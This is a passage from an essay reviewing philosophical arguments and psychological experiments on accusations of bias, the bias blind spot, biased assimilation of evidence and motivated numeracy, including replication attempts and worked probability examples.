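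The same applies to finding other explanations for a result. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than a neighbouring state without it, a supporter is likely to conclude that the penalty deters murderers. An opponent is more likely to look for another explanation for the difference, and if he finds a plausible one, the figures give him less reason to believe in deterrence. Kelly also observes that scientists spend much more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it. Nobody has time to examine every result equally closely, and it often makes sense to start with the surprising ones.

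However, Kelly thinks that people who have learned about belief polarization should be less confident of the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. Over the years, this habit leads them to collect objections to the evidence against their beliefs and very few to the evidence for them, so the evidence they have in mind becomes an unrepresentative sample. He compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold from a single acquaintance who passes on only the bad news. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you discover that your informant has been leaving out the good news, and then you have to revise your opinion.

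Kelly argues that the origin of a belief may still matter after its holder has found better reasons for it. Someone who picked up his political beliefs from his parents for poor reasons may say that he has better reasons now, but he may know so many arguments for those beliefs, and so few against, because he has held them for so long. Concluding from their origin that the beliefs are false would be the genetic fallacy, but the origin does suggest that he has not seen a fair sample of the evidence.

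In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) makes the bolder claim that people are often rationally required to believe that those who disagree with them are biased, even if they know nothing about how those people came to their views. Kelly, too, treats bias as a systematic departure from a standard, so anyone who is convinced of an answer will think that people who keep giving the opposite answer are biased, and those people will think the same about her.

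The dinner example produces a mild form of this disagreement. The student starts with a 30% chance that the critic is biased and, after hearing his objection, concludes that he probably is (56%). A guest who also starts at 30%, but is only 20% sure that phone bans work, should put the chance at 36%. Both reason correctly from the same remark, but they disagree about the critic because they already disagreed about phone bans. Neither may use the new figure to discount the remark again. So Kelly may be right that the student should think her critic is biased, but the student would still be wrong to ignore him for that reason.

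People seldom notice how much their own opinions affect whom they suspect of bias. The reviewer of *Bias* for Public Discourse (2023) recalls a colleague who wondered how he could teach about abortion fairly when he opposed it. He asked whether she would wonder the same about a professor who, like her, supported abortion rights. She answered, "But that's different", and went back to her office.

Kelly also suggests that accurate people may get further ahead, because somebody with unbiased views on a subject will tend to choose good sources and improve her views, while somebody with biased views will tend to trust the wrong people and get worse. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that being unbiased does not by itself make a person more rational in resisting her critics. The reviewer imagines a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence of it. He points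 north every time he is blindfolded and spun round, but he has no better reason to trust himself than somebody who is guessing. The objection matters for teaching because a student who is wrong can follow Kelly's reasoning as confidently as one who is right. *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly's set of replies to other critics, accepts that the credibility of his claims depends in some ways on further empirical research.

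### The study of forty schools

The student stopped reading the study of forty schools because one of its authors had written a newspaper column against phone bans. By Ballantyne's standards, she first needs a reason to think that taking a public position tends to distort research, and it plausibly does. She also needs to know when he wrote the column. If it came after the results, it may show only that the evidence persuaded him. She should then look for anything that might have limited his bias, such as an analysis plan published before the data came in, or a co-author who favours bans. She should also ask whether she has taken a public position herself. If she has argued for a ban in front of her class, her reason for distrusting the author applies to her too.

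Kelly would allow her to examine the study more strictly than one she liked. Suppose she does, and finds that half of the schools with a ban never enforced it. This is a real weakness regardless of who found it. But she knows she has not examined the two articles her own view rests on nearly as closely, so she should either examine them as closely or trust them less.

Neither philosopher gives her a good reason to close the page. Much of the apparent conflict between them arises because Kelly's 2008 article is mainly about evidence that people can examine for themselves, while Ballantyne's is about when to take another person's word. In *Psychological Reflections in the Philosopher's Mirror*, Celniker and Ballantyne (2024) say they are largely enthusiastic about the ideas in Kelly's book.

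### Alexander's case against arguments from bias

In *Caution On Bias Arguments*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) says he thinks that telling someone "you only believe that because you are biased" usually does more harm than good. He focuses more on the effects of such accusations than on whether they could be justified.

One of his reasons is that people can find a bias behind any opinion. Supporters of a colony on the moon may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may just dislike new technology. Alexander could be biased towards conservatism because he is a well-off straight white man, or towards liberalism because he is a college-educated atheist living near San Francisco. Accusations of bias easily become what Yudkowsky calls fully general counterarguments. People also notice biases against their own side much more than biases in its favour. When experimenters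 showed pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers a video about Israel and Palestine that was meant to be neutral, each group thought it favoured the other side.

Alexander also finds it hard to say who in a dispute is biased. If a plumber and a teacher argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more at stake, so perhaps people should trust her less. But if King Edward and a Jew argue about whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be terrible to discount the Jew's opinion because the decision affects him. The person with the most at stake often has the strongest motive to argue for one side and also knows the most about the subject. Alexander expects people to emphasise either the motive or the knowledge, depending on which suits them.

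His last objection is that the accused person can't do much with the accusation. A man already knows that he is a man. If someone tells him that this might bias him, he can re-examine his opinion. But if it still seems right, he has no obvious next step except to accuse the other person of a similar bias.

Apart from a Gallup poll and the experiment with the video, Alexander relies mostly on examples and his own experience. He does not show how often accusations of bias make people less reasonable. But he lists five cases in which mentioning a bias can be useful, and most of them fit the Bayesian example well.

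It is reasonable to point out a bias when it is surprising new information, for instance that a drug's manufacturer ran the trial that found it effective. If the student learns that the researcher at dinner works for a phone company, she may raise the chance that he is biased from 30% to 80%, and his objection will then lower her confidence by 3 percentage points instead of 15. Telling her that academics are only human should change nothing, because she had already allowed for that.

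People may also reasonably discount an opinion when they can measure its holder's bias. Alexander's example is a finding that 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats, which is more informative than a list of possible influences. But the figure doesn't measure how often their research is wrong.

It is also reasonable to discount a biased opinion when a less biased source is available. Someone who distrusts the manufacturer's trials can read trials by independent laboratories instead, but someone who distrusts all economists because they favour capitalism has no other experts on the economy to consult. One commenter on the essay suggested that people who accuse others of bias should name a specific source the other person may have missed.

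Alexander also makes an exception for private conversations between people who trust each other. If an intelligent, well-meaning friend tells him he may be biased, he takes it seriously. The friend may be wrong, but is less likely to be saying it just to win an argument.

Alexander thinks it is most valuable for people to consider their own biases, because they know more about their own history than a stranger does and are less likely to invent a bias for themselves. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he has met were nasty people who tried to hurt him. He responds by reading more communist books and looking for the best communist arguments he can find, rather than relying on introspection, which he says doesn't reveal which opinions are biased.

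## Experiments on seeing bias in others but not in oneself

Ballantyne's argument relies on research showing that people usually think they are less biased than others. The Stanford psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross ran the first experiments on this bias blind spot, which they reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They asked people how prone they and others were to various biases. They also told people about a bias most of them had just shown, and asked whether it had affected them.

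### The Stanford studies

In the first survey, 24 students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the words "tendencies" and "effects" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and that of the average American at 6.8. Students at a selective university may well reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 0.8 points, and for four of the eight biases it was too small to be statistically reliable, but overall the students still thought they were less biased than their classmates.

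The students did rate themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). These failings are hard to overlook. Someone who promised to finish a manuscript by September and is still writing it in November knows that she misjudged the time. The researchers concluded that people mainly deny the biases they don't notice.

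They tested this idea on 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, using sixteen biases. Six psychology students had rated how aware people usually become of each bias and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers thought they were less prone than other travellers to the biases that are hard to notice, but about equally prone to the others. However, most of the hard-to-notice biases were also embarrassing. The travellers' claims to be less prone to a bias correlated at 0.70 with how embarrassing it was and at -0.42 with how noticeable it was, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The survey therefore couldn't show whether the travellers failed to notice their biases or wanted to look good.

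The second study comes closest to teaching people about a bias. Ninety-one Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability, objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. On the next page they read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves better than average on qualities they consider good. The researchers then asked how their self-ratings would compare with the most accurate and objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said objective measures would rate them lower, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

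If half of the 91 students really were better than average, at most 46 of the 79 who said they were better than average were right, and at least 33 had overrated themselves. Only 19 admitted doing so, so at least 14 denied a mistake they had just read about.

But nobody can say which students these were, and each of them had some excuse. If 75% of people rate themselves above average and 50% are, up to two thirds of that 75% are right. A student who knew nothing else could reasonably assume that she was one of them, although at least a third of the students who assumed this would be wrong. She would need better evidence to call her ratings accurate, because a person can be above average and still overrate herself.

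The study also can't show whether reading about the bias changed the students' answers, because it had no comparison group that answered the question without reading the description. Perhaps only five students would have admitted to overrating themselves without it, in which case the description helped some of them. The 13% who thought they had been too modest aren't evidence of entrenchment either, because nobody had asked them before they read the description. The study does show that a short, clear description of a bias is not enough to make most people see it in themselves.

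In the third study, 20 pairs of strangers took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, matching photographs of people to written self-descriptions. The researchers made up the scores, telling one randomly chosen member of each pair that he or she had done better than 80% of Stanford students, and the other better than only 30%. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did (4.5 against 2.1 on average, out of 7).

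All the participants then read that some people rate a test as more valid when they do well on it. They saw both scores and both opinions of the test, and estimated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. Participants in the 15 pairs that had shown the bias rated the influence at 4.3 for their partner and 3.6 for themselves. When the researchers asked instead how much each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was too small to be reliable.

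Most of the gap in perceived influence came from the high scorers, who rated their partners at 5.0 and themselves at 3.7. Low scorers saw little difference. The high scorers may have been partly right about their partners, because low scorers had condemned the test more strongly than high scorers had praised it. Pronin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask anyone to judge a partner with the same score and the same opinion, so the study cannot show whether people see bias in everyone else or mainly in those who disagree with them.

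These were small studies, but the main finding has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the work in three experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, and published their plans before collecting the data. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, with a large effect (d = 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33). Unlike the Stanford students, they also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination (d = 0.34). The gap was larger for biases than for shortcomings, so people's failure to notice their own biases may explain part of the blind spot, but some of it probably comes from their habit of thinking well of themselves.

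### Why people miss their own biases

Emily Pronin, who was first author on the 2002 paper, gives a fuller explanation in her chapter in Zanna (2009), *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*. It starts from the fact that people usually don't notice a bias while it is affecting them. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a university instructor who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, and students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. They didn't realise that his manner had affected how they heard his accent, and even thought that his accent had made them like or dislike him.

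People look for their own biases by introspection, as Ballantyne pointed out, but introspection does not reveal biases that operate without their awareness. Pronin calls this misplaced trust in introspection the "introspection illusion."

People judge others by what they do. A student suspects a classmate of making excuses when he fails an exam and then calls it unfair. If she does the same, she remembers thinking carefully about the questions, and it may not occur to her that she is making excuses.

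Naive realism is people's conviction that they see the world as it is, and that those who disagree must be uninformed, unreasonable or biased. Someone who thinks she is seeing the facts expects other reasonable people to see them too. When they don't, she needs an explanation, and bias is an easy one to find. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue that disagreement itself leads people to see others as more prone to bias. On this account, the student with views on phone bans first decided that the study of forty schools must be wrong, and only then suspected the researchers of bias.

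Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested the role of introspection in 2007. They gave people the same social intelligence test, told them all they had done badly, and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was any good. The test-takers then rated its validity and said how biased they thought their rating was. Observers saw each test-taker's score and rating, and half of the observers also heard the recording.

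The more harshly test-takers criticized the test, the more biased observers tended to think they were (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation between test-takers' harshness and how biased they thought they were themselves was only 0.17, too weak to be reliable. Hearing the recordings did not change the observers' opinions, although most of them believed that the recordings were genuine and only 3 of the 27 test-takers had said anything to suggest that they might be biased. So even when observers knew what somebody had been thinking, they gave it little weight, while test-takers relied on their own thoughts.

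In another experiment described in Pronin's chapter, students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern states. Nearly all of them opposed it, but those from the Northeast had more reason to feel irritated. The description was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that other participants had found the colour annoying. Among the north-easterners, those who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who did not. Apparently, when they looked inward, they took their irritation as a sign of bias unless they had another explanation for it. The difference was only just statistically significant.

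Pronin and Kugler also tried teaching people about the limits of introspection. They recruited students who thought the study was about how well people understand scientific writing. Some read an article on how often unconscious influences affect judgement and how seldom people can detect them by looking inward. Others read an unrelated scientific article. In what seemed to be a separate experiment, the students then compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of their classmates. Those who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot, but those who had read about introspection did not.

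This lesson differed from the one in the 2002 study, which described a bias but did not explain why people fail to notice it in themselves. That explanation may be what helps. But because the students rated themselves relative to their classmates, they may have come to think worse of themselves or better of their classmates. The experiment also measured only what they said about their biases, so they may have gone on judging exams and opponents as before. Pronin herself does not rely on self-examination, and told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the best defence is to limit exposure to information that might cause bias, as orchestras do with blind auditions.

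### Two challenges to this explanation

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found only weak support for the role of introspection. They asked 404 adults in Canada and the United States to rate themselves and the average participant on six biases, and to say how they had reached each rating. In Pronin and Kugler's work, people reported relying mainly on introspection when judging themselves and mainly on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, by a wider margin when judging others. People who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others had larger blind spots, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Neither result is conclusive, because if people often can't tell what influenced a judgement, they may not know how they reached their ratings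 either.

Mandel and colleagues prefer the explanation that the questionnaires themselves produce much of the gap. A typical item begins with a statement that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. Participants then rate how much the average person shows it, and they can do this by repeating what they have just read. The statement gives them much less guidance for rating themselves. In a first experiment with 653 adults, 74% rated the average participant above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more from person to person.

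This would account for an odd result in the first Stanford survey, which also asked students about one of their parents. The students rated the parent as less biased than the average American on all eight biases, and did not rate themselves as less biased than the parent on any of them. Perhaps people think of anyone they know well as an individual to whom generalizations may not apply. This explanation fits the test-taking experiments less well, because their participants judged a particular person whose score and opinion they had seen. Researchers also need to measure people's actual biases to find out how accurate their self-ratings are.

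### Whether ability protects

In a 2012 study, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described biases such as outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and asked participants to rate themselves and an average person on each. Participants who scored higher on several measures of ability and thoughtfulness had somewhat larger blind spots, although intelligent people might have been expected to find it easier to apply a general finding to themselves. The researchers also gave participants problems that reveal the biases, to check whether those who thought themselves less biased were right. People with large blind spots generally did no better on these problems than people with small ones.

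The study found only that higher cognitive ability does not reduce the blind spot. It did not show that clever people are more biased, though The New Yorker reported it under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that the paper says twice that people with higher ability show less of most biases.

Other evidence on ability is mixed. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no relationship between the blind spot and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. People with higher maths scores had a slight tendency to have smaller blind spots. Both teams relied on self-reported scores, which participants may have misremembered or exaggerated.

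Mandel and colleagues avoided this problem by giving participants a short reasoning test. In both experiments, people who did better on it had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20 each time, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation. In the first experiment, higher scorers rated themselves as less biased than lower scorers rated themselves. In the second, the two groups' self-ratings did not differ, but higher scorers rated the average participant as more biased. The researchers do not explain why the pattern changed.

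The second experiment also included problems that measured participants' actual biases. More able participants did better on three of the six, so some of them had reason to feel less biased than average. But the size of people's blind spot for a bias was unrelated to how strongly they showed it, except for the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality, such as attractiveness, spills over to others. When people rated themselves as less biased than others, therefore, they were mostly not drawing on real insight into their own strengths. High ability does not seem to stop people from applying a lesson about bias mainly to others, although the correlations are too small to suggest that it makes them much more likely to do so.

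Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem either. Forensic experts, whose opinions can decide criminal cases, tend to see bias as a problem among their colleagues but see much less of it in their own work.

### People who strongly believe in bias

Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, come closest to asking whether people who know about biases have larger blind spots. They described sixteen everyday situations to 1,014 adults recruited online, without mentioning bias. In one, a professor evaluates a job candidate called Bill, whom she knows and likes. He has published about as many articles a year as the average member of the department. Half the participants imagined being the professor and predicted how they would rate Bill. The others predicted how a professor called Nancy would rate him.

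The scale ran from -4 to 4, and positive scores meant the judgement would follow the person's earlier opinion. Participants predicted an average of 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for themselves (d = 0.43). The situations contained no statement about people in general, so this gap cannot come from participants repeating one, which Mandel and colleagues suggest happens with the questionnaires. A second study with 1,004 people found similar gaps for prejudice based on sex, age, race and class.

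Participants also rated their agreement with ten statements, such as "People see what they want to see". Those who believed more strongly that such biases are common showed a larger gap between their predictions for themselves and for others, and the same pattern held for prejudice. Courses on cognitive biases try to teach this belief. If it increases the bias people expect from others more than the bias they expect from themselves, teaching it could widen the gap, as Paul and Yudkowsky feared.

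However, Wang and Jeon did not teach participants about bias. They measured beliefs that people already had. Someone who agrees that people see what they want to see may have learned it from a psychology course, a divorce or years of arguing about politics. Cynical people may both agree with the statements and expect the worst of Nancy. People who often notice bias in others may also come to believe that it is widespread, in which case the gap between the bias they see in others and in themselves produces the belief.

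The questions also overlap, because somebody who thinks that people in general are biased will naturally predict that Nancy is biased. Wang and Jeon acknowledge that participants may have been thinking of others when they answered the ten statements, and they call the link inconclusive for this reason. Their published results also imply that strong believers expected more bias from themselves than weak believers did, though the gap between the two groups was smaller than it was for bias expected from others. Strong believers therefore applied their belief in bias to themselves to some extent, which is a milder failing than exempting themselves altogether.

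Only an experiment with random assignment could show whether learning about biases causes people to see more bias in others than in themselves. The researchers would also need to know how biased people really are, because the gap could grow if the lesson made people's predictions about others more accurate but left their predictions about themselves unchanged.

In a third study, Wang and Jeon got rid of the gap by having participants make both predictions side by side. In the scenario, Steve dislikes a colleague called Sarah, Bob likes her, and Sarah gives $50 to a collection for someone whose house has burned down. Some participants predicted what Steve and Bob would think of the amount, while others put themselves in Steve's place and predicted what they and Bob would think. The second group expected almost the same degree of bias from themselves (1.11) as from Bob (1.14).

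They did this by rating Bob as less biased. Participants who were not part of the story had put his bias at 1.30 and Steve's at 1.46. Thinking about their own likely reaction apparently made people less suspicious of someone else's, but there was no sign that it made them more suspicious of their own. This could reduce hostility between people who disagree, but it might also leave real biases unnoticed on both sides. The same researchers recommend reminding students in introductory psychology classes that they are as susceptible to bias as anyone else.

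### What people do when they think others are biased

A person who thinks her opponents are biased may decide that there is no point in reasoning with them. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that the more bias they saw, the more they favoured aggressive over cooperative ways of dealing with them. In some of the experiments, prompting participants to see an adversary as biased made them respond more aggressively. People who received such a response in turn saw the aggressor as more biased and less deserving of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin describe the result as a spiral, in which each side's reaction confirms the other's suspicions.

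Because the researchers controlled whether participants saw bias, these experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than a survey could. A course on biases that makes students more suspicious of their opponents might therefore worsen their quarrels without changing their opinions. But the experimenters pointed participants towards bias in a particular adversary. A course that gives equal attention to students' own biases might have a different effect, and some researchers have tried to calm conflicts with lessons on naive realism.

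During the 2016 American presidential election, Michael Schwalbe, Geoffrey Cohen and Lee Ross studied the "objectivity illusion", by which they mean the belief that one's own side sees things objectively while the other side is biased. They published the results in 2020 as *The Objectivity Illusion and Voter Polarization in the 2016 Presidential Election*. They questioned supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump three times over the period of the televised debates. Both groups thought, to a similar degree, that their own side was influenced more by good reasons and less by bias than the other side.

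Voters who showed the illusion most strongly at the start later judged the debates more in their own candidate's favour, and their political attitudes became more extreme, even when compared with voters who had started out equally partisan. Because the illusion was measured first, the voters' later attitudes are less likely to have produced it, but some other trait, such as a general dislike of compromise, could have produced both.

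The voters' beliefs became firmer, which is consistent with entrenchment. Their opinion of their opponents predicted the change, but the researchers did not ask where that opinion came from, and voters can easily conclude that the other side is biased without studying psychology.

People may also miss out on useful advice because they think the person giving it is biased. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with large blind spots were the most likely to ignore advice from peers and experts. These people also learned the least from training meant to reduce their biases, so it may be least effective for those who need it most.

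## Studies of whether knowledge and ability make people more partisan

Yudkowsky borrowed his comparison of knowledge of biases to ammunition from research on political knowledge. If the comparison holds, people with more knowledge and reasoning skill should treat unwelcome evidence less fairly than people with less. Researchers have tested this mainly in the United States, using disputed subjects such as the death penalty, gun control and affirmative action (giving preference to disadvantaged groups in jobs or university admissions).

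### The death penalty experiment

Much of this research builds on the experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. From a survey of 151 Stanford students, they picked 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, the students first saw only the result and said how far it had changed their views, on a scale from -8 to 8. Then they read about the study's methods, some criticisms and a reply to the criticisms. They rated its quality, wrote a short essay explaining their rating, and again reported any change in their views.

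Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found a deterrent effect a quality rating 3.1 points higher than the other study's, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the penalty, and opponents said 1.7 points further against it.

Before they read the criticisms, the same students had said that each result moved them towards the position it supported. Supporters reported becoming 0.7 points less favourable when they learned that a study had found no deterrent effect. After reading the details and criticisms, they said this study had made them 0.7 points more favourable. The criticisms may have given them reasons to reject the finding, but no group read the details without the criticisms, so the experiment can't confirm this.

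The researchers also asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of asking for their views before and after. People who have just written an essay attacking a study may feel surer than before even if their views haven't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found that people reported moving apart on the death penalty. But according to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no repetition of the experiment that compared people's views before and after has found that the two sides moved apart. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence occasionally pushes individuals from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

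### Whether contrary evidence makes people more extreme

The 1979 experiment had no comparison group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock corrected this by randomly assigning nearly 700 people to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, one of each, or some other combination. Much like the Stanford students, the 118 people who read one of each thought the study that supported their view was better and said their views had become more extreme.

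When the researchers compared people who had read different combinations of studies, they found the opposite of polarization. Each study that found no deterrent effect lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found one raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Views on the death penalty itself changed less, and the studies that found a deterrent effect hardly affected liberals' support for it. People can oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

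The researchers found similar results in two other experiments, on gun control (about 2,100 people) and the minimum wage (about 1,200). Videos in favour of a higher minimum wage raised the hourly rate that Democrats wanted by about $1.50 and the rate Republicans wanted by about 80 cents. Videos against it lowered these rates by about $1.40 and $1.05 respectively. The researchers also looked separately at people with extreme views, people with consistent views, and supporters of each party. They found one hint of backlash, among people who thought gun control was unimportant, but it disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons.

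Guess and Coppock point out that people can think a study is poor and still learn from it. In their death penalty experiment, unwelcome studies changed participants' views even though participants rated them lower than welcome ones. The ratings alone would look like selective dismissal.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the "backfire effect", in which people who read a correction become more convinced of the mistake. The idea became well known through an experiment on the Iraq war, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments in which Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose divisive issues on which they would expect a backfire, but found no backfire on any of them.

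Contrary evidence therefore seldom makes people more extreme, at least in the short term. This weakens the case for entrenchment but doesn't rule it out. Someone who updates a lot on welcome evidence and only a little on unwelcome evidence will still grow surer over the years, even if no correction ever makes them more extreme. These experiments also tested ordinary people, most of whom had presumably never been taught how to dismiss a study as biased.

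### Political knowledge

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge suspected that earlier researchers had failed to find polarization because their materials were too dull to provoke a reaction. Many had also measured attitudes with a single question, so people who started near the end of the scale had little room to become more extreme. Taber and Lodge used arguments from organisations that campaign on gun control and affirmative action, and measured attitudes with six questions before and after each task.

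The researchers ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University in New York. In one task, students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, each hidden behind a button labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. In the other, they rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The researchers asked the students to be even-handed and told them that they would have to explain the dispute to other students. They measured political knowledge with seventeen questions, such as what majority Congress needs to override a president's veto, and compared the top third of students with the bottom third.

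The researchers expected knowledgeable students to be more biased, and called this the sophistication effect. It was clearest when students chose what to read. The most knowledgeable third took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side, so a knowledgeable opponent of gun control typically read six arguments against it and two in favour. Knowledgeable students also spent longer on the arguments they disliked. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they wrote more about unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and their comments on the unwelcome ones were nearly all critical. The most knowledgeable third did this more than the least knowledgeable third.

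The effect was less consistent when students rated arguments. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third strongly favoured arguments for their own side, while the least knowledgeable third did not. But on gun control in the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable.

Unlike most earlier researchers, Taber and Lodge found polarization when they compared students' attitudes before and after the tasks. After rating a balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, the top third held views about 27% more extreme than before. The bottom third also became more extreme on this task, but not on the other three combinations of task and topic. Students who had rated the arguments most unequally became more extreme, while those who had rated them evenly did not, as one would expect if the bias caused the polarization. However, each of these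 groups had only about forty students, all from politics classes at one university.

### Skill with numbers

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues asked whether people who are good with numbers interpret political data more fairly (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*). They gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then a table of results from an invented experiment. For some participants, the table showed whether a new skin cream had helped people with a rash. One version contained these figures, without the last column.

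| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Most people notice that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, and conclude that the cream works. To get the right answer, they have to compare proportions. A smaller share of people got better with the cream than without it, so in this version the cream did harm.

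Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. By swapping the column headings, the researchers could make the correct answer either "the ban reduced crime", which suited most liberals, or "the ban increased crime", which suited most conservatives.

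Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, people with high numeracy scores did much better than the rest, whatever their politics, and 75% of the top tenth were right. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth were right. High scorers did better than low scorers when the correct answer suited their politics, but hardly any better when it did not.

Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more likely people were to answer correctly when the correct answer suited them. The difference was 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy, a pattern they called "motivated numeracy". The 20-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

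"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" explains why more numerate people were more partisan by what they stand to gain or lose. One citizen's opinion has almost no influence on gun policy, so she loses little by being wrong about it, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them. If a numerate person glances at a table of gun-control data and sees the answer her side prefers, she has no reason to go on. If she sees the other answer, she does the calculation and discovers that her first impression was wrong.

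On this account, numerate people misuse their skill by applying it selectively. They did about as badly as everyone else at reading unwelcome data, and the gap was wider because they did better at reading welcome data. Selective use could still harm them in the long run, because they would find errors in the evidence against their side and overlook the same errors in the evidence for it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

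The finding became famous, but other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce it. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people read political data in their own side's favour, but that numerate people did so no more than others. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether their study counted as a failed replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters also argued that such failures might result from small samples that did not represent the American public.

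Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), after publishing their analysis plan. They found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, though the results varied between conditions.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed the complaint about samples by using a panel of 2,355 people whom a survey organisation had selected at random to represent the American population. They checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Participants saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

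Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, so they did show political bias. But people with high numeracy were more accurate than people with low numeracy by almost exactly the same margin whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the more numerate people were less biased, with a gap of only 2 points among those with above-average numeracy and 19 points among those below average. Fewer than 500 people saw that topic, though, and this contrast could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also reviewed earlier attempts by other teams and counted one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results, including the one by Persson's team.

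Later studies have not restored support for the original finding. A 2024 paper, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, found that numerate people were better at treating two opposing studies alike, but its test of whether numeracy made people favour their own side was inconclusive. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues reviewed earlier work in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025) and concluded that numeracy seems to help people reach correct answers without affecting how much they favour their own beliefs.

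On current evidence, numerate people are as partisan as others but more accurate. There is more evidence that politically knowledgeable people are more partisan, particularly in what they choose to read, but the main evidence here comes from small groups of students.

### How different starting beliefs can look like bias

Even when people do examine unwelcome evidence more harshly, they may have a good reason. Kelly defended unequal scrutiny by arguing that looking hard at surprising results is often a sensible use of limited time. It can also be reasonable to rate unwelcome studies as lower in quality, because a study that contradicts well-supported beliefs is more likely to be flawed than one that agrees with them.

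Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks 70% of studies on the question are sound and get the right answer, while the rest are flawed and equally likely to get either answer. If she reads that a study found a deterrent effect, she should think there is an 81% chance it is sound. If the study found no effect, she should put the chance at only 32%. Someone who is 90% sure of the opposite should rate the same two studies the other way round.

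She should still learn from the study she considers flawed. Reading it alone should lower her confidence that the death penalty deters crime from 90% to 61%, and then reading the study that supports her view should bring it back to 90%. In this example, a fair-minded person rates the two studies very differently, as the participants did in 1979, but balanced evidence doesn't make her any surer.

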